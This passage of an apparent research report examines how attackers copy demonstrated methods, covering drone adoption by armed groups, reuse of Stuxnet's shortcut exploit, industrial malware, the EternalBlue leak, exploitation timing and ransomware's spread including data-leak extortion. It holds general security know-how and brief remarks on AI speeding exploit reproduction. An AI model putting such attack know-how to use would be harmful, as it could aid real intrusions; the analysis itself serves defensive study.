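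The lag also depends on which demonstration the adopter could have copied. A cartel could not have built the aircraft that the United States used in 2001, but it could buy drones like those Islamic State flew over Mosul. Counting from Mosul cuts the Jalisco cartel's lag from nineteen years to about four. The shorter lag makes imitation more plausible but does not show that the cartel got the idea from Islamic State, since by 2020 anyone with a commercial drone and a small explosive might have thought of combining them.

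Hamas and al-Qaeda took up suicide bombing much sooner after their contact with Hezbollah than after the Beirut bombing, so direct teaching seems to explain their timing better than publicity does. But historians are more likely to look for a teacher when a group has adopted a method, so the record may leave out groups that received training and never used it.

Falling prices best explain why so many groups adopted commercial drones within a few years. Islamic State's success with them at Mosul may have sped up adoption. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that Hezbollah and Hamas had already shown other groups what drones could do. None of the adoption studies can separate the effect of these examples from that of cheaper drones, because both reached most groups at about the same time.

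A comparison between groups can reveal only the effects of factors that differ between them. If every group saw the same videos from Mosul and could buy the same drones, neither the videos nor the availability of drones would predict which groups adopted them, even if the two together caused the entire increase. Chávez and Swed could detect the effect of affiliations because affiliations differ from group to group. Their result helps explain which groups adopted drones, but it explains much less about why adoption rose so quickly in the 2010s.

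A strong effect of affiliations also doesn't show that groups taught each other, because affiliated groups often have similar enemies and aims and might choose the same weapon independently. They can also pass on the weapon itself. Iran has supplied drones to several of its allies, and Braun suggests that the Nigerian group Boko Haram lacked the network it would have needed to import them. The supply of weapons explains the spread of suicide bombing less well, because the materials were cheap and easy to get. In that case, affiliated groups are more likely to have passed on training or a belief that the method was acceptable.

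The spread of armed drones among states is a better case for separating the effect of seeing a weapon work from the effect of being able to get it, because all governments had seen armed drones work long before China's exports changed what some of them could buy. AI models could allow a similar comparison if a company released one in some countries months before others, and attackers in the countries still waiting could not easily get around the restriction.

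## What attackers reused after Stuxnet and other exposed cyberweapons

Computer attackers usually leave code on their victims' machines, and anyone who finds it can study and reuse it, whereas a government that watches another country's drone strike only learns what a drone can do. When researchers found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, other attackers got both proof that such an attack was possible and a working copy of the weapon. Many of them reused one of its parts, but very few have tried anything like the whole attack.

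### What the discovery of Stuxnet revealed

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code*, it interfered with the equipment that set the speed of the plant's centrifuges to damage their rotors, while the staff saw normal readings. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had released it together. It spread far beyond Natanz, to an estimated 100,000 computers or more.

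Before Stuxnet, engineers knew that commands sent over a network could wreck machinery. A US government laboratory had destroyed a generator that way in a 2007 test, and television news showed the footage. Stuxnet showed that an attack could also succeed against a real, guarded plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet.

Stuxnet was not the first sabotage software. SentinelOne's *fast16* describes a program from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculation software, so that a whole facility would get the same wrong answers. But researchers did not explain what fast16 was until April 2026, so for two decades it could not encourage imitators outside the small circle that knew about it.

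According to the New York Times, President Obama feared that if the United States admitted to using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use the admission to justify their own attacks. An attacker who already believes that sabotage is possible might still hold back because nobody else does it, and a famous precedent weakens that restraint.

### The Windows shortcut flaw

The part of Stuxnet that other attackers reused most was an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The flaw was in how Windows displayed shortcuts, the small files that point to other files. On a vulnerable computer, just opening a folder containing a malicious shortcut would run the attacker's code. This helped Stuxnet spread on USB sticks to computers that weren't connected to the internet.

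Sality, an older criminal worm, was using the flaw by July 2010, about a month after the discovery of Stuxnet, according to Kaspersky's *The echo of Stuxnet*. Microsoft released a patch in August, but many people never installed it. Between November 2013 and June 2014, Kaspersky's security products detected exploits for the flaw more than 50 million times, on more than 19 million computers. About 64% of the detections were on Windows XP, which was outdated by then.

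These numbers greatly overstate how many attacks there were. Kaspersky's *The 0-day Vulnerability exploited by Stuxnet still threatens users* (2014) explains that a worm on a neglected server automatically fills a shared folder with malicious shortcuts, and Kaspersky's software records a detection each time a protected user opens that folder. One infected server in a large office could therefore produce thousands of detections without anyone deciding to attack. Kaspersky could not separate such detections from real attacks. The number of attackers must have been far smaller still, since a worm keeps spreading long after its author has lost interest.

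The Windows flaw that Stuxnet used to spread remained the most commonly encountered one for years. Of users who encountered any exploit, 27% encountered one for this flaw in 2015 and 24.7% in 2016, according to Kaspersky figures cited in Packet Storm's *Windows Bug Used To Spread Stuxnet Worlds Most Exploited*. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Highlights from the 2016 HPE Annual Cyber Threat Report* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise also ranked the flaw first, with 33% in 2014 and 29% in 2015.

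The shortcut flaw still ranked first among exploits in 2016, but attacks using it had apparently declined. Kaspersky's *Exploits* reports that about 4.3 million users encountered an exploit that year, so roughly 1.1 million of them encountered this one. Unless Kaspersky had changed how it counted, that is a steep fall from the earlier 19 million computers in eight months. The flaw probably stayed first because worms are hard to get rid of, not because new attackers were adopting it.

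Some attackers had used the flaw before Stuxnet became public. Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* describes a worm called Fanny, apparently written in July 2008, that spread through it. Fanny's makers were the Equation Group, a very advanced hacking team that researchers widely link to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Stuxnet's developers added the shortcut exploit only in March 2010, so they were reusing it themselves, probably with help from the people who had it first. A Chinese-speaking group called Naikon also used the flaw in about 2009, and may have found it independently or picked it up from someone else's attack.

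Kaspersky had a copy of the Fanny worm from December 2008, but the company's software labelled it as a variant of ordinary criminal malware and nobody looked at it closely. The exploit Fanny used was therefore in circulation for a year and a half before it became widely known. Criminals adopted it on a large scale only after researchers had recognised it and published what it did.

Sality's operators clearly copied from Stuxnet, but this is weak evidence of contagion. Their worm was already infecting computers by other means, and Stuxnet gave them a better way to do it. Nothing about this reuse suggests that they had become more interested in sabotage.

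### Iran and the attack on Saudi Aramco

The most quoted evidence that a government learned from attacks like Stuxnet is a top-secret NSA memo from April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* quotes the main passages. In April 2012, somebody carried out a destructive cyberattack on Iran's oil industry. That August, Iran destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, the first such attack the NSA had seen from Iran. The agency concluded that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn" from what others did.

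This passage compares the Aramco attack with the attack on the Iranian oil industry, not with Stuxnet. Stuxnet destroyed machinery through its controllers, whereas the Aramco attack erased files on ordinary computers, which is much easier. The passage does not name who attacked the Iranian oil industry, though The Intercept presents the memo as evidence that Iran learned from the West.

The similar targets, similar damage and gap of only four months all fit imitation. Kaspersky researchers who examined the Aramco malware in August 2012 also thought a copycat was more likely to have made it than the original attackers. But a government that wanted revenge might well have thought of deleting files on its own.

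The NSA had better evidence about Iran's motives. Citing intercepted communications, it judged that attacks on American banks, which also began in August 2012, were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear programme, and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. The attackers overwhelmed the banks' websites with traffic, a method criminals had used for years. Stuxnet may therefore have helped to provoke these attacks, even though they reused nothing from its design.

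The NSA wrote the memo for a meeting with its British counterpart, and the published passages give the memo's conclusions but omit most of the supporting evidence. They are good evidence that American intelligence officers believed Iran was learning from its attackers and wanted to retaliate. They cannot show that Iran reused any of Stuxnet's code, or that it would have avoided destructive attacks if it had not been attacked first. At the time, the NSA had no sign that Iran was planning a destructive attack on the United States or Britain, but it could not rule one out.

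### How much industrial malware there is

If Stuxnet had inspired many attackers to try sabotage, malware built for industrial equipment should have become common after 2010. Counting it requires a definition, because ordinary malware often ends up in factories. *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025) gives the definition that the industrial security company Dragos uses. Industrial control systems (ICS) are the computers and controllers that run physical processes. Dragos counts software as ICS malware only if it can communicate with or alter these systems, its makers intended to harm an industrial site, and it works.

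By June 2025, only nine malware families had met all three conditions. The years below are when the first known attack took place or, for malware that was never used or was used mainly to spy, roughly when it became known.

| Malware | Year | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 2010 | Damaged centrifuges at Natanz |
| Havex | 2013 | Gathered information from industrial networks |
| BlackEnergy2 | 2014 | Gave intruders access to industrial operators' systems |
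| CRASHOVERRIDE | 2016 | Cut off electricity in part of Kyiv |
| TRISIS | 2017 | Shut down a Saudi oil and gas site |
| Industroyer2 | 2022 | Targeted a Ukrainian electricity company, which stopped the attack |
| PIPEDREAM | 2022 | Came to light before any known attack |
| Fuxnet | 2024 | Jammed communications with sensors on Russian gas, water and sewage networks |
| FrostyGoop | 2024 | Cut off heating to about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv |

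Eight new families appeared in fourteen years, or about one every 21 months. Only CRASHOVERRIDE, TRISIS and FrostyGoop are known to have interrupted an industrial process, and none of the eight is known to have made machinery destroy itself as Stuxnet did.

The number of imitators is probably smaller than the number of families. Governments or security researchers have linked at least five of the eight to Russian state hackers, and CRASHOVERRIDE and Industroyer2 to the same unit. Similarly, a few persistent groups account for most of the surges in chemical attacks. Three of the four families that appeared from 2022 onwards were used in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The war explains that cluster better than the example of Stuxnet, which was discovered twelve years earlier.

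Longer lists use looser definitions. *Awesome ICS Malware*, a public catalogue, includes fast16 and Shamoon, although Shamoon, the malware used in the Aramco attack, could not operate industrial equipment. An engineer quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Malware Threats Accelerate Across Critical Infrastructure* counts "over 11" families, but the article does not explain what qualifies. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says that new malware families did not define the most serious industrial threats of 2025.

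Two newer programs could lengthen Wylie's list. ZionSiphon has circulated since 2025 and is clearly meant for industrial systems, but DomainTools (2026) found that a programming error stops it from activating where its makers intended. By Wylie's definition, it is broken or unfinished malware. Neural Override controls Windows computers remotely and uses AI to plan attacks. It can also send commands to industrial equipment, according to Monitum OT's *Python remote-access trojan uses AI to plan attacks and send SCADA commands* (2026), which summarises an analysis from early December and reports no victims. Unless someone shows that its industrial commands work and that its makers meant to harm industrial sites, the firmest count is still nine.

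All these counts cover only what researchers have found. Since fast16 went unexplained for about twenty years, there may be others like it.

### Why sabotage like Stuxnet stayed rare

Sabotaging a particular plant takes detailed knowledge of that plant. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) argues that fast16's makers needed almost complete inside knowledge of what their target was calculating and how. Stuxnet's makers also had to know which controllers Natanz used and how its centrifuges would fail. A copy of Stuxnet does not give an attacker this information about any other plant.

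The TRISIS attack shows how hard the work can be even for a capable group. The attackers wrote software for one manufacturer's safety controllers, which use a communication protocol found on no other equipment, and they found a previously unknown flaw in those controllers. They caused several shutdowns at the Saudi site. Wylie points out that they could have done that with much simpler software, so they presumably wanted something more specific. If so, they failed despite their skill and their access to the plant.

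But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some industrial attacks are much easier. FrostyGoop used a common industrial protocol to turn off heating in midwinter. In 2023, Dragos found a Chinese-language toolkit with about 175 exploits for industrial products, all based on publicly known flaws. Wylie judged it more likely to be a tool for testing defences than malware. Anyone who could program and wanted to attack industrial equipment had plenty to start from, but the number of malware families still grew slowly.

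Lyons (The Register, 2025) offers a simpler reason, which is that attackers seldom need special code. They can disrupt a factory or a waterworks with ordinary malware, or by getting into equipment left exposed to the internet. From late 2023 into 2024, a group that Dragos calls BAUXITE installed a general-purpose backdoor on more than 400 such devices. Wylie left the backdoor off the list because it could steal data or wipe the device but had no industrial functions.

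BAUXITE overlaps closely with CyberAv3ngers, a group the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In October 2023, CyberAv3ngers boasted online about attacking petrol stations in Israel. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a campaign by the group against industrial systems in the water sector that were reachable from the internet. Iran, the target of Stuxnet, now appears to sponsor far cruder attacks on other countries' industrial equipment. The anthrax hoaxers of 1998 also settled for an easier version of what they had seen on the news. But Iran had many reasons other than Stuxnet to attack Israel in 2023.

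Few attackers gain much from breaking machinery. Spies want to remain unnoticed, and criminals can extort money from a company without touching its controllers. That leaves mainly governments at war or close to it, and they have to consider how the other side will respond. Stuxnet may have persuaded several governments that such sabotage was possible without giving them a reason to use it.

In September 2026, an anonymous researcher published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code. This makes the worm easier to study but should be of little help to attackers. The flaws the worm used to spread were patched many years ago, and its payload works only on equipment like that at Natanz.

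### The tools leaked in 2017

The NSA's tools were far more useful to other attackers because they worked on ordinary Windows computers anywhere. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of them and published one, an exploit called EternalBlue, on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

On 12 May, a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and demanded payment, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June, a second worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit. It started in Ukraine, through an update to accounting software, and then crippled companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian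 military.

WannaCry allows an unusually good comparison because the attackers used it both before and after they had the leaked exploit. The security company Symantec found that the versions used from February to April 2017 were almost identical to the later one, differing mainly in how they spread. They reached only a handful of organisations. The attackers and their aims were the same, so the exploit probably explains most of the jump in scale.

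NotPetya's use of the leaked EternalBlue exploit is weaker evidence that the leak led to new attacks. NotPetya could also spread by stealing passwords, which worked even on patched computers, and Russian hackers had been attacking Ukraine for years. Without EternalBlue, there might still have been an attack on Ukraine in June 2017, though perhaps one that did less harm elsewhere.

The leak of a tool is more like a common cause of later attacks than like a famous success that others copy. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue without having publicly attacked anyone with it, and two governments' hackers used it within eleven weeks, in WannaCry and NotPetya. NotPetya's developers may have learned from WannaCry, but they could equally have taken the exploit straight from the leak. Researchers studying the attacks' timing could easily mistake them for contagion.

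The leaked files also mentioned fast16, in a list of other hackers' software that NSA operators were to ignore. The list became public in 2017, but researchers took nine years to work out what the name referred to. Attackers could use EternalBlue immediately, but they could do nothing with the name fast16 unless they already had the software.

Attackers can also obtain one another's weapons without any publicity. Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* found that a Chinese group, APT31, had copied an Equation Group exploit years before the Shadow Brokers leak and used it against American targets. APT31 had access to the original files and may have found them on a computer that Equation Group had hacked. Kaspersky counted more than 80 flaws used by 35 sophisticated groups and campaigns from 2010 to 2016, and about two-thirds of the flaws had more than one user. Some of this overlap will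 have come from independent discovery or shared suppliers.

### What happens after someone publishes a flaw

Famous leaks are rare, but researchers and companies publish thousands of software flaws a year, enough to measure how attackers in general respond to new information.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure and mostly hit very few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

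Much of this rise must have been copying, because many more people now knew about the flaw, but some of it may have come from the original attackers. Once a flaw is public, a group that had used it sparingly to avoid detection has reason to use it widely before its targets install the patch. The sample also includes only flaws that somebody had already found worth exploiting, so the typical published flaw would show a much smaller increase.

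*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) examined whether the details of a flaw matter, beyond the knowledge that it exists. It compared flaws that their finders disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made the first attack more likely, and attacks then spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The total number of attacks did not change, but they came earlier in the flaw's life, when fewer people had protected themselves.

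The two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways, since the finders chose how to disclose them. Still, the result is plausible, because attackers can often work out the details of a flaw from its patch. Withholding details would then mainly delay attackers. The delay helps a great deal if defenders use it to install patches, but much less if they leave millions of computers unprotected for years, as they did with the shortcut flaw.

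Attackers seem to have become faster since these studies. The security company Mandiant estimates the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. This estimate fell from 63 days in 2018 to below zero in 2024, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch was released.

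More zero-day attacks can push the average time from patch to exploitation below zero even if the speed of copying hasn't changed, because attackers who use a zero-day have not copied it from anything public. A negative average is therefore easy to misread as evidence of very fast copying. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws five days after the patch and a fifth flaw 55 days before it. The average is minus seven days, although nobody who learned of a flaw from its patch took less than five. If attackers had also exploited the fifth flaw five days after its patch, the average would be five.

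SafeBreach's *AI and the Vulnerability Lifecycle* (2026) cites a finding by another company, VulnCheck, that attackers had exploited 29% of 2025's known exploited flaws on or before the day of publication. For the other 71%, publication came first, so copying is at least possible.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time between a serious flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. The number of newly published serious flaws with confirmed exploitation also doubled, from 71 to 146. Officials may have become quicker at updating the list, which could explain the shorter times but would not easily explain the doubling.

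Even so, the 146 flaws for which Rapid7 counted a confirmed attack were only 0.8% of the serious flaws published that year. Attackers pick the few flaws that are easy to use against many valuable targets, so an average over published flaws is a poor guide to what will happen after any particular one is published.

AI could make all kinds of copying cheaper. SafeBreach cites a test from September 2025 in which an AI system reproduced 51% of the published flaws it was given, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Kutscher reports that some malware already queries AI models while it runs, but does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. If AI does start causing breaches directly, attackers will probably turn published flaws into attacks faster, whether or not they have heard of GTG-1002.

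## How ransomware gangs copied what paid

Attackers now exploit some published software flaws within days, but they took decades to make much use of ransomware, software that makes a victim's files or computer unusable until the owner pays. A biologist tried it in 1989, and two cryptographers published a sound method in 1996. It became a large criminal business only after a program called CryptoLocker made money in 2013.

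### An idea that waited until 2013

Joseph Popp, an evolutionary biologist, wrote the first known ransomware, the AIDS Information Trojan. It told users about their risk of AIDS. After the computer had restarted 90 times, the program scrambled the names of their files and demanded a licence fee to restore them. Popp had left the key inside the program, so anyone who took it apart could undo the damage without paying.

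Young and Yung (1996) showed in *Cryptovirology* how an attacker could avoid this mistake. They used public-key cryptography, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. The malicious program carries only the locking key and the attacker keeps the other, so studying the program does not help the victim. A victim who pays gets a key that is no use to anyone else. Young and Yung tested a working version on a Macintosh but did not publish its code. They also suggested that attackers could demand electronic money.

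Few people took the idea seriously. Young and Yung recalled in *Cryptovirology: The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware* (2017) that some listeners saw no advantage in it over wiping the victim's disk, and others insisted that no victim would pay. One reviewer wrote that their 2004 book on the subject was of "little practical use" to people who studied malware.

Criminals who knew the method still had no evidence that victims would pay, and in 1996 they had few good ways to reach victims or collect money. Most home computers went online only for short periods, over a telephone line. By 2005, criminals were using a program called GPCode to encrypt documents and demand $100 to $200 through e-gold, an early online currency, but no great wave of imitators followed. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of "blockers", ransomware that only locked the computer.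 Blockers were a weaker threat because victims could often remove them with security software and keep their files.

CryptoLocker appeared seventeen years after the paper, so attacks do not always follow soon after a method is published. The paper may still have done harm, because CryptoLocker's makers may have learned the method from it or from someone who had read it.

### CryptoLocker and its imitators

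CryptoLocker appeared on 5 September 2013. SecureWorks' *CryptoLocker Ransomware* estimates that it infected 200,000 to 250,000 computers in its first 100 days. The malware's makers used strong encryption, kept the unlocking keys on their own servers and soon settled on a ransom of $300 or two bitcoins. Victims who paid generally got their files back.

Bitcoin probably mattered less to this success than its later importance suggests. SecureWorks talked to American victims and concluded that most who paid had used MoneyPak, a prepaid card sold at Walmart and pharmacies, because bitcoins were hard to get.

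Nobody knows how much CryptoLocker earned. Bitcoin transactions are public, so researchers can add up the payments that match the ransoms its makers demanded. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (Conti, Gangwal and Ruj, 2018) identifies 804 such payments, worth about $449,000 at the time. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2018) estimates about $520,000 and cites another group's estimate of roughly $2 million. All these figures leave out ransoms paid through MoneyPak.

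The most famous figure is much higher. In 2014, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware* repeated an estimate that victims had paid more than $27 million in the first two months. At $300 each, that would require about 90,000 people to have paid, or 38% of the computers infected by the following April. SecureWorks thought that at least 0.4% of victims had paid, and probably many times that, but even if 4% of 250,000 victims had paid, the total would have been only $3 million. The $27 million may include money that passed through the gang's bitcoin addresses for other reasons. Conti and colleagues found that those addresses had received $42 million, only about 1% of which clearly came from ransoms.

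Potential imitators would have heard the larger figure for CryptoLocker's earnings, $27 million. A security executive quoted on Vulners said the ransomware was supposed to have made that much, "so copycat versions are coming".

Some CryptoLocker copycats had already appeared. Infopackets' *CryptoLocker Copycats Emerge, Demand $150 Ransom* describes an early one, called Locker, that charged half of CryptoLocker's ransom. *'PowerLocker' Project Shows Criminal Interest in Ransomware Growing* (Lemos, 2014) reports that a programmer advertised a similar program, PowerLocker, for $100 in December 2013, though researchers never saw any working code. The security company Sophos (2013) warned the same month that criminals were planning new ransomware made with automated kits.

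CryptoDefense followed in late February 2014 and earned at least $34,000 in its first month. Silicon UK reported that the ransomware's makers had left the decryption key on the victim's computer, nearly repeating Popp's mistake of 25 years earlier. One reader commented that the makers had fixed the error within a day of the security company Symantec writing about it.

The most successful early imitator was CryptoWall, whose first versions closely copied CryptoLocker's appearance and behaviour. It was spreading by November 2013, although its makers did not activate it until early 2014. Conti and colleagues traced $2.2 million in ransoms to CryptoWall, about five times what they found for CryptoLocker, and another $2.3 million in payments that were probably ransoms. Police seized CryptoLocker's servers in the late spring of 2014, but CryptoWall's makers kept collecting ransoms until December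 2015.

Most imitators did much worse. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues examined 35 kinds of ransomware from 2013 to mid-2017 and found that three of them took more than 85% of the money. Even WannaCry, which made headlines around the world, collected only about $100,000. An imitator who judged the business by its most famous successes would have greatly overestimated their own likely earnings.

### Maze and the threat to publish stolen files

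The next big change is better evidence of copying, because ransomware gangs took up a new tactic that didn't have to be invented from scratch. In November 2019, a gang called Maze attacked Allied Universal, a large American security staffing company, and demanded 300 bitcoins, then worth about $2.3 million, according to Check Point Research's *Ransomware Evolved Double Extortion*. The company did not pay. Dissent (2019) reported in *Allied Universal Breached by Maze Ransomware, Stolen Data Leaked* that Maze then published almost 700 megabytes of the company's files, supposedly a tenth of what it had stolen.

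Security experts quoted in Vumetric's *Ransomware Attackers Leak Stolen Data* (2019) were not surprised that attackers had leaked stolen data, but thought the tactic might not become widespread because it required different skills. It spread within months. Maze opened a website to shame victims who refused to pay, and by mid-2020, thirteen active gangs were leaking stolen data, according to *Ransomware cartel*. The number of sites did not quite match the number of gangs. For example, LockBit, one of the imitators, opened a site in 2020, closed it around when it began sharing Maze's, and later opened a new one, according to Bisson (2020).

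Maze shut down in November 2020 (Paganini, 2020, *Maze ransomware is going out of the business*), but other gangs kept using its tactic of stealing victims' data. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, found data theft in 76% of the cases it handled in the third quarter of 2025 (Briefly, *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*) and in the same share in the second quarter of 2026 (Coveware, 2026, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*). Some attackers now skip encryption and extort victims with the stolen data alone.

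Sophos notes that gangs had long threatened to expose data before Maze began releasing it, and that another gang, REvil, began doing so at about the same time. Seeing gangs carry out the threat in public was new, and it could have made other victims take such threats more seriously, whichever gang made them.

Allied Universal's refusal to pay also makes it less clear that gangs were copying a success. In public reports, the first imitators had seen Maze fail to collect a ransom but get a great deal of news coverage. They may have thought the next victim would be more frightened, or heard privately that other victims were paying Maze.

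Better backups are a possible common cause. A company with good backups can restore its encrypted files but still has reason to fear the publication of stolen data. If more companies were restoring their own files, every gang would have needed a new threat at about the same time. That could explain why gangs were looking for one, but it explains less well why so many chose leak sites within a few months of seeing Maze's.

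### Ransomware for rent

Most people who wanted to copy these attacks could not have written the software, and even CryptoDefense's makers got the cryptography wrong. They could instead use what criminals call ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers supply the program to customers, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the ransoms with the developers. Conti and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such services and ready-made kits allowed even a novice to launch ransomware. One of those kits, eda2, was free software its author had released for educational purposes. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced about $15,000 in ransoms to it.

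Newcomers can also buy access to a victim's network from initial access brokers, who break in and sell to the highest bidder. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, which summarises a report by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis. Chainalysis attributes the drop partly to AI, which it says makes it easier to produce access in bulk. But the lower price may also reflect lower quality, since the firm that collected the prices describes much of the access on sale as cheap and limited in use.

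Renting and buying lower the capacity barrier but don't quite remove it. In 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, Coveware saw attackers move between computers inside the victim's network, often using the same tools as its administrators. Someone has to do that work, so an affiliate with no skill at all could probably manage only small attacks on poorly protected victims.

Renting out ransomware also helps new tactics spread. If a developer adds a leak site, all of its affiliates can use it immediately, even if they have never heard of Maze. The thirteen gangs of mid-2020 may therefore have included many more than thirteen attackers but made only about thirteen decisions to copy. American banks reported 267 kinds of ransomware between 2022 and 2024, but that count is also a poor guide to how many people were using them.

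### What victims have paid

Chainalysis publishes yearly totals of cryptocurrency ransom payments worldwide, and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, publishes yearly totals of the ransom payments that banks and other financial firms report to it. The table combines figures from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story*, The Record, Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* and FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). FinCEN's 2022 total is calculated from the 77% increase it reports for 2023.

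| Year | Total paid (Chainalysis) | Total paid (FinCEN) | Share of victims who paid (Chainalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $567 million | About $620 million | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million so far, likely to reach $900 million | Not yet published | 28.8% |

Coveware's figures also show that the share of victims who pay fell from about 85% in 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, as reported in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. The share reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026. Among victims threatened only with the publication of stolen data, it was 15%.

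A survey by Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted had paid, close to the average for the past four years. Attackers encrypted data in only 56% of attacks, so if no other victims paid, about 27% of all victims did, which is near the other two estimates. It is still unclear how much has changed, because victims who lose access to their files may be about as likely to pay as ever, while more of the attacks are of kinds that victims can ignore without serious harm.

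Victims who do pay are paying more. Chainalysis found that the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,565 in 2025. Coveware reported a median of $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but an average of $1.88 million, mainly because a group called Silent Ransom had extorted very large sums from law firms. Its members tricked employees by telephone and sometimes walked into offices posing as computer support staff.

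### Whether lower payments or police action reduced imitation

Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, even though a much smaller share of victims paid. The number of claims is a bad measure of the number of attacks, because gangs mostly use leak sites to list victims who have refused to pay. If the share who paid fell from 50% to 25%, the number of victims listed would rise by half without any more attacks. The increase in claims is therefore weak evidence that poor returns do not discourage attackers.

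Ransomware as a whole also did not become much less profitable. Chainalysis's first estimate of payments for 2024 was $813 million, almost the same as its first estimate for 2025, because victims made fewer but larger payments. Attackers' costs had also fallen, as the price of network access shows. A researcher at the security company Darktrace told The Record that developers can earn money from subscriptions to their software, so whether victims pay may matter little to some of them. A few enormous ransoms may also attract newcomers who never hear about the attacks that earned nothing.

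American authorities disrupted a leading gang, ALPHV, in December 2023, and American and British authorities disrupted LockBit two months later. According to FinCEN's data, the total paid in ransoms was about a third lower in 2024 than in 2023, but the number of incidents fell by only 2%. Nearly all the reports involved a payment, so the number of incidents is closer to a count of ransoms paid than a count of attacks. The median ransom fell by only 11%, which suggests that much of the drop in the total came from fewer very large ransoms. ALPHV had taken more money than any other kind of ransomware in the data, so disrupting it probably stopped some of the highest-earning attackers while most others kept operating.

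Chainalysis concluded that police action had broken the large gangs into many small ones. This helped some victims, because some of the new groups use badly made programs, and experts can unlock the files without a ransom. But the breakup is not evidence that fewer people wanted to join in. Two gangs, The Gentlemen and DragonForce, were new to Coveware's list of the five most common attackers in the second quarter of 2026.

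The LockBit operation may have done more good by changing what victims believed. Police found that the gang had kept stolen data after taking money to delete it. In June 2026, customers of a company called Klue learned that a second criminal group had samples of data that a ransom had supposedly protected. Coveware thinks such cases are making victims less willing to pay. If so, publicity can also work against imitators, since potential victims read the same news.

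### Visible profit, or better tools and payment systems

Those who saw the first copies of CryptoLocker appear were sure that its success had prompted them. Kevin Haley of Symantec told Silicon UK that this success "is driving other groups into adopting the same techniques". Young and Yung later described a spiral in which news coverage of attacks drew in more criminals, whose attacks brought more coverage. Neither claim rests on evidence from the criminals, and Young and Yung had spent two decades warning about this crime. But the timing supports both claims. Bitcoin had been trading for three years before CryptoLocker, and prepaid vouchers and e-gold were older still, so a new payment method alone cannot explain why so many similar programs appeared within six months.

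Rented tools are a weak alternative explanation for those first copies, because the rental trade grew largely out of the same success. The programmer who offered PowerLocker for $100 was imitating CryptoLocker and also supplying other imitators. It is much harder to tell whether imitation or rented tools drew in the people who joined later, because a newcomer in 2018 could read about large ransoms and rent the software on the same day.

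Extortion had also proved profitable before CryptoLocker. A screen-locking program called Reveton had been spreading since late 2012, and blockers had been common for years before that. Criminals were already moving in this direction and might have adopted encryption without CryptoLocker's example, perhaps a year or two later. CryptoWall's makers also spread their program through Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that had helped distribute CryptoLocker, so the two gangs shared a supplier as well as a method.

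Payment systems explain how large the ransomware business grew better than they explain how it started. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the ransom payments in FinCEN's data. A victim could pay a $300 ransom with a prepaid card, but a company could hardly have bought enough cards to pay $1 million. Without cryptocurrency, CryptoLocker would probably still have had imitators, but most of them would have had to rely on small ransoms from many people.

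## Attackers' own words in memos, forums and prompt logs

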